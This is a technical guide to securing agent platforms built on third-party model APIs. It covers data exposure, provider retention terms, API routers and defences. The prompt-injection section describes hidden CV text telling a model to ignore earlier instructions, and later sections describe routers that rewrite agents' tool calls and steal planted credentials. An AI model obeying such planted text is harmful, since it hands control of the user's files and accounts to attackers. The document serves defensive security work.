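# Securing agent platforms built on third-party model APIs: data exposure, guard models and sandboxes

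## Mapping what an agent sends out and whom the platform has to trust

A language model is a program that takes in text and generates more text. Model providers, the companies that run the most capable models, keep them on their own servers and sell access through an API, an interface that other companies' software calls over the internet. An agent platform buys this access to run agents for its customers. An agent works through a task by calling the model many times and acting on the output, for instance by reading files, querying a database or running commands.

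Securing an agent platform differs from securing a chatbot. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, points out that a model without memory or tools takes one input and gives one output, so filtering both is enough. An agent keeps state between steps and calls privileged tools such as code interpreters, file systems and payment services. Customer data leaves the platform at every step. The model may reply with a command, which the platform may run on a machine that holds the customer's files and passwords. Anyone who builds or audits an agent platform therefore has to know what data leaves it and who handles that data on the way.

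### The agent loop

The harness, the platform's own code that calls the model, starts by assembling a request. The system prompt holds the platform's standing instructions, and the tool definitions list the available actions, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. The history follows, containing the customer's request and everything that has happened since. The harness sends all of this to the provider. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is structured output that names a tool and fills in its arguments. If the model returns a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the call and its result to the history, and sends the whole request again. The loop ends when a response contains no tool call.

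The model does not execute tools. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the provider never receives the code behind a platform's tool, only the tool's definition and whatever result the platform sends back. The exceptions are tools that Anthropic runs on its own servers, such as web search and code execution. A single request can trigger several searches on those servers before the platform receives any response, so the harness cannot inspect each call before it runs.

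Even the first request contains more than the customer typed. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists what OpenAI's coding agent Codex inserts before the user's message: a description of file permissions and network access, instructions gathered from several sources, and the current working directory. In Bolin's example, the directory path includes a username, and the user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The model returns a command that prints the file, Codex runs it, and the next request repeats every earlier item and adds the command and the file's text. The platform also cannot read everything it passes along, because OpenAI returns the model's reasoning encrypted and Codex includes it in the next request for OpenAI's server to decrypt.

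### How often a secret leaves

As Willison explains in *How coding agents work*, models keep no memory between calls, so the software around them has to resend the conversation each time. Suppose the system prompt and tool definitions take up 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one, the unit in which providers bill text), each step adds 2,000 tokens of tool calls and results, and the software always resends the full, unshortened history. Call number *k* then contains 5,000 + 2,000(*k* − 1) tokens. Over 30 calls, the fixed part comes to 30 × 5,000 = 150,000 tokens and the history to 2,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 29) = 870,000, for a total of 1.02 million. The last request contains everything in the earlier ones but is only 63,000 tokens long, so the platform has sent each token about 16 times on average. Doubling the run to 60 calls would raise the total to 3.84 million tokens, because the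 history part grows roughly with the square of the number of calls.

Suppose the agent opens a configuration file after call 3, and the file contains a database password. The password enters the history, and requests 4 to 30 all carry it, so one read leads to 27 transmissions. If a filter removes the password just before call 10, six requests have already sent it. If the platform switches to a second provider halfway through the run, that provider also receives the password, even though the agent read it before the switch. A filter that checks only what the customer types would miss the password.

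The model may also repeat the password in a command it writes. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026) notes that output tokens become input tokens on the next turn. The history then holds a second copy of the password, which is harder to remove because Anthropic requires the harness to return the model's tool-call blocks unchanged during tool use.

The numbers in the example are realistic for coding agents. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran an agent on 500 programming problems with eight models, four times each. Their agent carried the full history forward unchanged, and input tokens dominated the cost even with discounts for repeated text. The run they traced round by round took 31 rounds. *Evolving Ensemble of Agents* (2026) reports that Codex sessions averaged 13 turns and that 94.1% of input tokens were repeats the provider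 could serve from a cache, close to the 94% in the worked example. An experimental run of about 186 million tokens contained only 13 million tokens of new material. Caching lowers the bill, but Codex still transmits the repeated text with every request.

Some systems don't resend the whole conversation with each request. Codex compacts a conversation once it passes a set length, replacing the history with a shorter list of items. According to Bolin, the list includes an opaque encrypted item, which the platform can't search for the password. A platform can also let the provider store the conversation. OpenAI lets a request refer to an earlier response instead of repeating it. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes message threads, a beta feature that lets the platform send only the new messages. The password then crosses the network once, but the provider has to store it between calls.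 OpenAI saves response objects for 30 days by default and puts no such limit on conversation objects. An Anthropic thread expires five minutes after its last request, and Anthropic deletes it within an hour of its last use. Codex doesn't use OpenAI's version, mainly to keep each request self-contained and to support customers who have opted out of data retention.

### Who can read and who can change

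Each company that handles these requests can fail to protect their confidentiality or their integrity. In a confidentiality breach, someone reads what they should not, as when a provider's employee looks up the password. In an integrity breach, someone changes what they should not, such as the package name in an install command. Many controls protect against only one of these. A contract that requires the provider to delete prompts does not stop commands from being altered, and a rule that blocks dangerous commands still leaves the provider with the full prompt. An integrity breach can also lead to a confidentiality breach, because an attacker who can change a command can make the agent upload a private file.

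The parties below appear in the order a request reaches them, with the tool services last. An API router accepts model requests at one address and forwards them to one of several providers. Some platforms run their own router, usually called a gateway, and others buy the service from an outside company.

| Party | Can read | Can change |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Its own task, files and answers | The task, its files and its instructions to the agent |
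| Platform | All prompts, responses and tool results, and its keys for the provider | The system prompt, the tools, the history, and which tool calls run |
| Gateway or API router | Every request and response that passes through | Prompts on the way out; answers and tool calls on the way back |
| Model provider | Every request, in readable form | The model's output, including any tool call |
| Provider's subcontractors | Whatever their work exposes, up to full prompts | The output, if they control the machines that run the model; otherwise the records they hold |
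| Tool services | The arguments of the calls they receive | Their tools' descriptions and results, which enter later requests |

The platform's own row includes a less obvious weakness. Anthropic accepts histories containing assistant messages that the model never wrote, which is convenient for developers but also lets an intruder who can edit the platform's stored history falsify the record of what the model did earlier.

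A router can read and alter the traffic between an agent platform and a model provider. Web encryption (TLS) protects a connection between two endpoints, and the router is one of them. As Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, the router ends the platform's encrypted session and opens a separate one to the provider. In between, it holds the prompts, tool results and credentials in plain text. It can also rewrite a tool call in a way that still fits the expected format, and the platform never sees the original. In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) report that some routers abuse this position and that no provider enforces a cryptographic check between the client and the model that would expose the change. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) notes that responses to coding agents contain file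 edits and shell commands, so a router that alters them can alter the customer's code.

Providers ordinarily need the prompt in readable form to run the model on it, and the platform cannot see what happens to the text afterwards. FINOS's *Hosted-provider data-handling exposure*, an entry in a threat catalogue for financial institutions, describes a firm left "without control over data it no longer holds" when the provider offers no guarantees on encryption, retention or deletion. Subcontractors, such as the cloud company whose machines a provider rents, are even harder to assess because the platform usually has no contract with them. Olejnik warns in *Online inference with LLMs is a security and privacy risk* that smaller services may relay a prompt through several others by a route the user cannot see.

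Tool services receive much less text than providers do, but that text can still be revealing. *IntentMiner* (2025) concerns third parties that handle tool calls correctly but still infer the user's goal from them. Dishonest tools are worse, and *MalTool* (2026) sorts their harmful behaviour by whether it damages confidentiality, integrity or availability (whether a system works when people need it). Tools also influence the agent through the text they supply. *A2M* (2026) describes agents treating what a tool returns as trusted feedback about the world, and Chu describes a malicious tool server that hides instructions in its tools' descriptions to extract data.

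### Prompt injection

Hidden instructions of this kind are a form of prompt injection, in which someone plants text in content that an agent reads and the model follows it as if it came from the user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's software that asks a model to score CVs against a job's requirements. A candidate adds hidden text to a CV, telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the candidate for interview. If the model complies, the candidate has changed the software's decision without having access to the software.

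A language model receives the system prompt, the customer's request and a fetched web page as one sequence of tokens, and it predicts the next token from the whole sequence. It has no equivalent of parameterised queries, which developers used to solve a similar-looking problem in databases. Attackers typed database commands into web forms, and the database ran them. Parameterised queries pass the command and the user's data separately, so the database engine never treats the data as a command.

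Developers label which text in a prompt comes from the system, the user or a tool, and providers train models to give tool output less authority. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats these labels as good engineering practice but not as a hard security boundary. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activity while it read identical passages under different labels, so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. They then labelled user messages from 200 real conversations as tool output. Across four models, the wording outweighed the label, and the classifiers still gave the text an average probability of 76–88% of being user text and never more than 20% of being tool output.

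This confusion also predicted whether attacks worked. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the success rate rose from 2% where the planted command registered least as user text to 70% where it registered most. The four models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and larger ones may distinguish the labels better. Many models do ignore crude injections. In another of the team's tests, all but one resisted at least 98% of them. Ye and colleagues attribute this to training on familiar attacks, and cite human testers who came close to 100% success against models with near-perfect benchmark scores.

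David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, so platform designers should assume the worst case, in which whoever wrote the planted text has direct access to every tool the model can call.

### Adversaries and controls

Planted text is one of several threats. A model can also produce a destructive command with no attacker involved, and outsiders can learn something even from encrypted traffic. Xie and colleagues list what a router's operator can still see when the content is encrypted, including the length and timing of requests and responses, and the provider's address. Someone watching the network can see much of this too. In the table, a sandbox is an environment that limits what executed code can read, change and reach, and a guard model is a classifier that labels text or tool calls as allowed or not.

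| Adversary | Asset at risk | Property at stake | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious customer | Other customers' data; the platform's keys | Both | A separate sandbox and separate credentials for each customer |
| Author of planted text | Files and accounts within reach of the agent's tools | Both | Narrow tool permissions and human approval, with a guard model as an extra filter |
| Intermediary, such as a router | Prompts and secrets; tool calls | Both | A direct connection to the provider, or a router whose code the platform can verify |
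| Provider insider or intruder | Prompts and responses, especially stored ones | Mainly confidentiality | Short retention, and removal of sensitive data before sending |
| Network observer | Content, if unencrypted; otherwise the size and timing of traffic | Confidentiality | TLS for the content; padding or altered timing for the rest |
| Misbehaving model | Systems that the agent can modify; data it can send out | Both | A sandbox, limits on network access, and approval for risky actions |

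A control that works well against one adversary can be useless against another. Xie and colleagues built a router that handles plain text only inside a hardware enclave, a processor-protected region that the machine's operator cannot read or alter. Their design assumes that the provider and the model are honest. If the model produces a harmful tool call, the router delivers it unchanged, and the platform has to stop it in the harness or contain it in the sandbox.

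## Choosing a provider's data terms

Once a prompt reaches a model provider, the platform has to rely on the contract. Providers tend to summarize the contract as a promise not to train on customer data. A provider that keeps this promise may still store a prompt for a month, let an employee read it if a classifier flags it, keep another copy because the agent uploaded a file, process it abroad and pass it to a subcontractor. The contract covers each of these practices separately, and the terms vary with the model, the feature and the company selling access.

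Platforms that handle sensitive data usually ask for zero data retention (ZDR), a provider's commitment not to store prompts and responses once it has returned the response. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offer ZDR, mostly subject to approval, and all list exceptions. Terms described here are as of late 2026 unless otherwise dated. Providers revised them several times that year, so an auditor should save a dated copy of each terms page.

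### Training

OpenAI has not trained on API data since March 2023 unless the customer opts in. According to its *API and data retention*, Anthropic does not train on retained data without the customer's express permission. Google's policy depends on whether the platform pays. Under its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, Google uses whatever developers submit through the unpaid service to improve its products. Human reviewers may read these submissions, and Google tells developers not to include anything confidential.

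A paying platform can still end up on the unpaid terms. Google's *Data logging and sharing* describes a Contributor Tier that takes up to 50% off token costs for some models, including Gemini 4 Argon, in return for letting Google use the data for product improvement and training. The discount is tempting for agent platforms because agents resend so much text. Developers enable the tier project by project, so an auditor has to check the project settings as well as the signed contract.

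### Retention and human review

Providers store prompts mainly to look for misuse. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days by default. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives a similar limit, deletion within 30 days. Anthropic's developer documentation says that it does not retain conversation content by default, except with its newest models. Both statements can be true if 30 days is a maximum, but a platform that relies on Anthropic not retaining conversations should have that written into its contract.

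Google has two sets of data retention rules for its Gemini models. Under Google's *Abuse monitoring*, last updated in April 2026, Google keeps Gemini API prompts, context and outputs for 55 days, and authorised employees may assess flagged content. Platforms can also buy Gemini through Google Cloud's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, formerly called Vertex AI. Google may log prompts on that service only after a classifier detects suspicious activity, and keeps them for up to 90 days. Customers with a negotiated Master Agreement are exempt from this logging by default.

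OpenAI offers approved customers two data controls. Modified Abuse Monitoring removes customer content from the monitoring logs but leaves all data-storing features in place. Zero Data Retention (ZDR) also removes the content from the logs, and it makes OpenAI's two main text endpoints ignore any request to save a response. A platform that has "opted out of logging" may have only Modified Abuse Monitoring.

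Providers may keep some flagged data even under ZDR. Anthropic may keep flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years under ZDR, and its standard terms allow it to keep the classifier's scores for up to seven years. A platform whose customers test the security of their own systems is likely to have more requests flagged than most, because those customers' legitimate requests resemble attacks. OpenAI retains images that its scanner identifies as possible child sexual abuse material and reviews them by hand, regardless of the customer's settings.

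### Storage by features

Zero data retention (ZDR) works best for a plain request and response. Agents use many features that need storage, and ZDR doesn't cover most of them. OpenAI's exclusions include stored conversations, hosted agents, uploaded files, vector stores (searchable collections of documents) and batch jobs. Background mode, which lets a long request run while the harness checks back for the result, stores the response on disk for about ten minutes.

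Anthropic's zero data retention (ZDR) terms exclude batch jobs, code execution, uploaded files and its connector for outside tool servers. Anthropic keeps batch jobs for 29 days, data from code execution containers for up to 30 days, and uploaded files until the customer deletes them or they expire. The API accepts ZDR customers' requests for most excluded features without an error, and the data follows each feature's own retention policy. Upgrading Anthropic's web search tool can also take requests outside ZDR, because versions from February 2026 onwards filter results by running code unless the developer switches the filtering off. A harness that allows only approved features and tool versions would catch both mistakes.

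Google's *Zero data retention in the Gemini Developer API* lists more settings to check. The Interactions API, which manages conversations, stores their state unless each request turns storage off. An agent that uses Google Search to support its answers leaves prompts and outputs with Google for 30 days, and the customer cannot disable this. On Google Cloud, Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* gives a limit of three days for search queries and recommends a different search product to customers who need ZDR. Google Cloud also writes some cached data to disk for up to 24 hours by default, although customers can turn that off. (Caches can leak information in other ways, which a later section covers.)

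Google last updated its Gemini API page on zero data retention (ZDR) in May 2026. Since then, it has turned on developer logs by default for ordinary text-generation calls in projects created on or after 26 October 2026. These logs belong to the developer, are separate from the abuse-monitoring logs and are kept for up to 55 days. The May page does not mention them, so a platform approved for ZDR should check whether this logging is on in its newer projects.

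### Location and subcontractors

A provider may store data in one region and process it in another. OpenAI offers storage in ten regions but runs models locally only in the United States, Europe and the United Arab Emirates. If a platform chooses the United Kingdom, OpenAI stores its data there but may process and temporarily hold the text elsewhere. Every region outside the United States requires approval for a data-retention control. OpenAI's regional storage commitment also excludes "system data", which covers billing records, account details and the schemas that define the format of structured output. Anthropic caches such schemas separately from messages and forbids customers to put health information in them. Platforms should therefore keep customer names and other personal details out of schema field names and lists of allowed values.

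Subcontractors can also see readable text. Cloudflare decrypts requests to OpenAI's American and European addresses within the chosen region. OpenAI's zero data retention (ZDR) does not bind the tool servers that OpenAI contacts on the platform's behalf, which apply their own retention policies.

### Buying the same model through a cloud company

Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell other companies' models, and it is not always obvious which company is the data processor, the one that handles data on the customer's behalf. Google Cloud offers an "Anthropic managed" version of Anthropic's Claude models, for which Anthropic is the processor, and a "Google managed" version, for which Google is. Amazon is the processor for Claude on its Bedrock service, but Anthropic is the processor for the separate Claude Platform on AWS and for Claude in Microsoft Foundry.

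Zero data retention (ZDR) approval does not transfer between sellers. A platform that has ZDR from OpenAI and moves to the same flagship models on Google Cloud must apply again through Google, and OpenAI reviews the request. Until the request is approved, Google logs all prompts and responses for up to 30 days. According to one Google page, these logs are stored in the United States, but according to another, they are stored in the region the customer selected. A European platform should get Google to confirm the location in writing.

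Bedrock customers set a data retention mode for each account or project. In "none" mode, AWS neither writes requests to durable storage nor shares them with the model's maker. It blocks calls to any model that requires retention, which is much safer than silently retaining the data. The European Sovereign Cloud edition of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* lists additional rules for particular models, including 30-day retention of flagged traffic for most OpenAI models.

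Microsoft's 2025 documentation for OpenAI models on Azure stated that prompts were not available to OpenAI and that approved customers could turn off storage for abuse review. Platform operators should check the current version before relying on either point.

| Route and date of terms | Default retention | Who gets ZDR | Main exclusions from ZDR | Flagged content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API, November 2026 | Up to 30 days in monitoring logs; saved responses also 30 days | Approved customers, by organisation or project | Conversations, agents, files, vector stores, batches | Suspected child abuse images kept even under ZDR |
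| Anthropic API, December 2026 | Deletion within 30 days | Approved organisations | Batches, files, code execution, tool-server connector, message threads; Fable and Mythos models | Up to 2 years, even under ZDR |
| Gemini API, paid, April–October 2026 | 55 days | Approved projects | Search and Maps grounding, files, explicit caches | Employees may review |
| Gemini API, unpaid, April–October 2026 | 55 days for monitoring; Google also uses content to improve products | Google describes ZDR only for paid use | Not applicable | Employees may review |
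| Gemini on Google Cloud, late 2026 | Suspicious prompts only, apart from caches and stored features | Customers who avoid or disable the storing features; Master Agreement customers skip prompt logging | Search and Maps grounding, Deep Research sessions | Up to 90 days; employees may review |
| OpenAI flagship models on Google Cloud, late 2026 | All traffic, up to 30 days | Projects that OpenAI approves | Operational and billing metadata | Employees may review |
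| Amazon Bedrock, late 2026 | Varies by model | Accounts or projects set to "none"; full ZDR for OpenAI models on request | Models that require retention; background mode | Up to 30 days for most OpenAI models |
| Claude in Microsoft Foundry, December 2026 | Anthropic's terms | Set for each Azure subscription | Subscriptions with access to Fable or Mythos | Up to 2 years |

### Extra conditions on the strongest models

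Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a stricter rule for Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 and the Mythos models, requiring at least 30 days' data retention wherever customers buy them. The Mythos models share Fable's underlying models but are available only to approved partners. An organisation with zero data retention (ZDR) can enable retention in one workspace and keep ZDR in the others. This works if the platform can reliably send only less sensitive tasks to the workspace with retention.

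Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the company stores requests because some attacks are visible only across many of them, as when someone sends hundreds of variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. A monitor that discards each request after checking it cannot detect the pattern. This is a sound argument for keeping some history, but it means storing honest customers' traffic too. By default, Anthropic's staff cannot read the stored conversations. A small group of reviewers can open them through a controlled route, for instance after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access.

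Sources conflict on who holds the data when a model runs on another company's cloud. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, AWS told customers to choose a mode that allowed data sharing with model providers, and said that Anthropic required human review. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) found no alternative mode for the model. Anthropic now states that retained data stays within AWS or Google Cloud, but Google still tells Fable 5 customers, on its abuse monitoring page, to enable sharing with Anthropic. An auditor should check the live setting and ask both the cloud provider and Anthropic who can open the logs.

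OpenAI, by contrast, committed in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026) to keep offering ZDR. It also previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for patterns across related requests while the customer holds the stored content. If the system finds a risk, OpenAI learns its category and severity but does not see the text. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts the plan with Anthropic's rule. The difference has since narrowed. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar arrangement, in which activity data stays in the customer's own cloud account and alerts go to the customer, without requiring review by Anthropic's staff.

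By November 2026, OpenAI's terms also allowed it to withdraw zero data retention (ZDR) on particular models from a particular customer, with advance written notice. It can do this in two ways. In the first, OpenAI keeps the content in encrypted logs and excludes human review unless the law requires it. In the second, which OpenAI reserves for investigating or preventing severe risks, it may keep flagged content and have people read it. A platform that has promised ZDR to its own customers needs a second model ready in case it receives such a notice.

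In all these documents, "customer" means whoever holds the API account, which is usually the agent platform rather than the business whose data the agent handles. Until its new system is ready, Anthropic offers eligible customers temporary ZDR on Fable "for their own internal business applications". That wording does not obviously cover a platform serving outside clients. Anthropic has separate provisions for products built on Claude, some of which may pass ZDR on to their own business customers under agreed terms. If the customer holds the monitoring data, the platform also has to secure an archive of its clients' prompts, and its staff may have to read them when an alert comes in.

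### Court orders

Legal obligations also override retention limits. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 over the use of its articles and sought ChatGPT's outputs as evidence. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had asked it to delete. By OpenAI's account, the order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team and API customers without ZDR, but not ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers using ZDR endpoints. OpenAI therefore had to keep the data of API customers relying on 30-day deletion, with no end date. OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025, but it had to keep data it had already set aside.

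On 7 November 2025 Wang also ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million de-identified ChatGPT logs, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. The logs were consumer conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. According to OpenAI, the sample excluded API customers and ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu and Business. To protect users' privacy, Wang relied on de-identification and a protective order restricting who could see the logs. De-identification removes details such as names and email addresses, but a long conversation can still reveal who wrote it.

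Zero data retention (ZDR) protected data better than a deletion schedule because it left little or nothing to preserve. A platform that stores its own transcripts, whether for debugging or for the new monitoring systems, can itself be ordered to preserve them.

### A breach at a provider's vendor

Attackers can also obtain customer data, and they may find a vendor easier to enter than the provider. In November 2025 an attacker exported data from Mixpanel, a company OpenAI used to analyse visits to its developer website. OpenAI told customers that the data included API users' names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details and account identifiers, but no prompts, responses, passwords, API keys or payment details. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and warned customers about phishing. This risk mattered to agent platforms because the data identified people likely to have access to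 API keys.

The attacker took no prompts, so the incident is weak evidence about how well providers protect prompt logs. It involved account data, which ZDR does not cover, and it began at a vendor that the platforms had not chosen.

### Duties under GDPR and US health law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) distinguishes the controller, who decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, who handles it on the controller's behalf. Typically the platform's business customer is the controller, the platform is its processor and the model provider is a sub-processor. Article 28 requires a written contract between the customer and the platform, and another between the platform and the model provider. The platform may process the data only on documented instructions, must secure it, and must delete or return it when the service ends. It needs the customer's authorisation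 before using a model provider, must impose the same data-protection obligations on that provider, and remains liable to the customer if the provider fails to meet them. Under a general authorisation, a platform that adds a second provider as a backup must tell its customers first and give them a chance to object. Transfers outside the European Economic Area need their own legal basis.

In the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) requires a hospital, for example, to sign a business associate agreement (BAA) with a platform that handles its patients' data. The platform then needs its own BAA with the model provider. These agreements limit how each company may use the data and require safeguards and breach reports. They do not necessarily require ZDR. Anthropic treats HIPAA readiness as an alternative to ZDR and offers its Covered Models through the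 HIPAA-ready API despite the 30-day retention. According to Anthropic, its agreement covers only the organisation that accepted it, so a platform with several accounts has to check each one.

The two kinds of approval also cover different features. Anthropic's web fetch tool can qualify for ZDR, but the health agreement doesn't cover it. A ZDR customer's request to use the tool succeeds, while HIPAA-enabled organisations get an error for most features that agreement doesn't cover.

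### Questions for an audit

An auditor should see a written answer to each of these questions, with the clause, setting or approval that supports it.

- Which company is the processor for each model the platform calls, including backup models?
- Has anyone enabled data sharing, a training discount or developer logging in any project?
- Does the ZDR approval name the organisation, project or workspace that production traffic uses?
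- Which features and tool versions does the harness use, and which of them fall outside ZDR?
- How long does the provider keep flagged content, who may read it, and will it tell the platform?
- Can the provider withdraw ZDR or add retention for a new model, and how much notice must it give?
- Where does the provider process data as well as store it, and which subcontractors can read it?
- Will the provider tell the platform about a court order or breach, and how quickly?
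- Do the platform's promises to its own customers go further than the provider's promises to the platform?
- What evidence does the platform have that the provider honours ZDR, beyond the contract and any tests of the route?

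## Checking the route between the platform and the model

A contract binds only the company that signed it, and a prompt may pass through several companies before it reaches a model. When a platform buys access through an API router, at least one of those companies can read every prompt and rewrite every response. In 2026, two research teams sent traceable secrets along these routes to test for abuse. Both found theft, and one also found routers that altered the commands agents were about to run.

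### Where the encryption ends

Web encryption doesn't protect a platform from its own router. The router ends the harness's encrypted connection and opens a second one to the provider, so a dishonest router can change the traffic between the two without causing a certificate error. The certificate check confirms only that the harness has connected to the intended router.

Routers also buy from other routers. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* repeats an example from an April 2026 study of routers by Liu and colleagues. A developer buys cheap access from a reseller on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. The reseller pools keys from a larger aggregator, the aggregator sends its requests through the commercial router OpenRouter, and OpenRouter passes them to the company that runs the model. All four can read the full text of the requests, but the developer configures only the first hop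 and cannot see the rest. An honest router late in the chain cannot tell whether an earlier one changed the request.

Longer chains are riskier. If each hop had an independent 4% chance of misusing the secrets it handles, the chance that at least one hop in a chain of four misused them would be 1 − 0.96⁴ ≈ 15%.

Such relays are common. Help Net Security's *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region* (2026) reports that the security company Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data and later more than 80,000. The relays pool accounts with American model providers and issue their own keys to customers, so the provider sees only the relay. Most run one of two free programs by the same developer, and the latest version of the newer program includes a feature for auditing prompts. According to Team Cymru, the sellers who supply the accounts exploit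 promotional offers and may also steal credentials. A platform that buys unusually cheap access may therefore be sending its customers' data through an account that the provider could close at any time.

### Routers that altered commands and used secrets

Liu and colleagues tested 28 paid routers, bought from Taobao, Xianyu (a second-hand marketplace) and Shopify storefronts, and 400 free ones collected from public communities. They sent requests through each router and looked for changes in the returned tool calls. They also planted canaries, unique fake secrets each put in only one place, so that any use of one shows that someone has read that place.

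One paid router and eight free ones, 2% of those tested, inserted malicious code into tool calls. Seventeen routers (4%) used Amazon Web Services credentials that the researchers had planted, and one took cryptocurrency from a wallet whose private key had passed through it. The routers tested came from the cheap end of the market, so these figures are weak evidence about large commercial routers. They are also minimum counts, because a router that copies a secret and never uses it leaves no trace.

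A short test would have missed some of the altered commands. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* (2026) describes one case where the changes began only after 50 requests, and another where they appeared only in sessions that ran commands without asking a person for approval. An auditor who sent a router 20 test requests and approved each command by hand would have found nothing wrong in either case.

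An honest router can also expose its customers if the access it buys comes from a leaked key or a poorly secured relay. To test this, Liu and colleagues leaked one of their own OpenAI keys on Chinese forums and in chat groups where people share API access. Strangers used it to generate 100 million tokens, and the traffic included more than seven sessions of the coding agent Codex. The researchers also set up poorly secured relays on 20 domains and 20 internet addresses. Outsiders made more than 40,000 unauthorised attempts to use the relays from 147 addresses, and then built them into working routes.

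About 2 billion tokens of other people's traffic passed through these decoys, including 440 Codex sessions from 398 projects or machines, and 99 credentials. In every session, whoever controlled the relay could have sent back a shell command, and in 401 (91%) the agent was running commands without human approval. The users had presumably configured some other service and didn't know a research team was handling their code. The 91% figure comes from people using very cheap access and may not hold for agents in general, but many commercial platforms also run agents unattended.

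### Checks the harness can run

Liu and colleagues tested three defences by building a malicious router and using it against four public agent frameworks. All three defences run on the client side, so a platform can adopt them without help from the router or the provider. Rankiteo, a cybersecurity ratings company, reported the results.

The first defence is a policy gate that allows only commands on a local list. It stopped both rewritten shell commands and substituted software packages, but also blocked 1.0% of harmless items. It works best for agents with narrow jobs. A coding agent needs a long list, and an attacker can look for something harmful that the list permits.

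The second defence looks for unusual responses. It uses an isolation forest, an algorithm that repeatedly splits data at random and flags items that end up alone after only a few splits. It caught 89% of the injected commands and wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless items. If that false-alarm rate applies to each tool call, a run of 30 harmless calls will produce two false alarms on average. An unattended agent would either stop often or need a rule for overriding the alarm. An attacker who knows what normal responses look like can also imitate them.

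The third is an append-only log kept by the harness, with entries of about 1.26 kilobytes each. It prevents nothing, but after an incident it can help the platform work out which sessions went through a bad router. It records only what reached the harness, so it can't show what the model originally wrote.

None of these checks protects confidentiality, because a router that forwards every response unchanged and keeps a copy of every prompt would pass all three. The gate also won't detect a false statement in an ordinary answer, or a subtle bug in code that the agent writes to a file with a permitted command.

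### Signed responses

The harness has no way to verify that a tool call is the one the model produced. According to Rankiteo, the study proposes that providers sign their responses, much as mail servers sign email under the DKIM standard. The sending domain signs each message with a private key and publishes the matching public key, which the receiving server can use to detect changes made in transit.

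The provider would sign the tool's name, its arguments and the name of the model in each model response. The harness would check the signature before running anything, and the check would fail if a router had changed even one character of the signed content. The signature would also have to cover a fingerprint of the request. Otherwise a router could replay a genuine response from an earlier conversation, or alter the prompt and return the model's signed answer to the altered version.

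Signing would complicate two common practices. Many providers stream a response piece by piece, so the harness would have to wait for the end of a tool call before checking and running it. Routers also translate between providers' formats, which would break the signature unless they also passed on the original response.

A signature shows only which company signed the response. If a model host quietly forwards requests to another company and signs whatever comes back, the signature will still be valid. Signing also doesn't stop the router from reading the traffic. Routers that handle plain text only inside a hardware enclave are meant to prevent this, and a later section covers them.

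### Testing which model answered

A router or host can also cheat by running a cheaper model than the one it charges for. It may use a smaller model, or a quantised version of the right one, with the weights rounded to save memory. This can be a security problem for an agent platform because a weaker model may follow planted instructions that the advertised one would resist.

To check which model an endpoint serves, auditors send the same prompts, with the same settings, to the endpoint and to a trusted reference, then compare many responses from each. They need many because models pick their words partly at random, so the same model rarely gives the same long answer twice. Asking the model for its name doesn't prove which model answered, because the router can write the reply itself. If the model's weights are public, the reference can be a copy that the auditor runs, but for a closed model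 it has to be the provider's own API.

A common way to compare the two sets is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It needs a function *k* that scores how similar two responses are, for example by how many characters match position by position. If *x* and *x′* are responses from the reference, and *y* and *y′* are responses from the endpoint, then

MMD² = E[*k*(*x*, *x′*)] + E[*k*(*y*, *y′*)] − 2E[*k*(*x*, *y*)]

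where E means the average over many pairs. When both sets come from the same model, responses are as similar across the sets as within them, and the result is close to zero. To judge whether a result is too large to be chance, the auditor mixes the two sets, splits them at random, and recalculates the score, hundreds of times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits score as high as the real one, the endpoint fails.

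Gao, Liang and Guestrin tested this method in their 2024 paper *Model Equality Testing*. With an average of ten samples per prompt, it had a median power of 77% across a range of alterations, so it caught a typical alteration about three times in four. They then checked 31 commercial endpoints serving four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and 11 gave responses that differed from those of Meta's released weights. At the 5% level, one or two of 31 honest endpoints would fail by chance, so most of the 11 were probably real differences. These differences need not have been fraud, because quantisation, a hidden system prompt or a wrongly formatted request can also make an endpoint fail.

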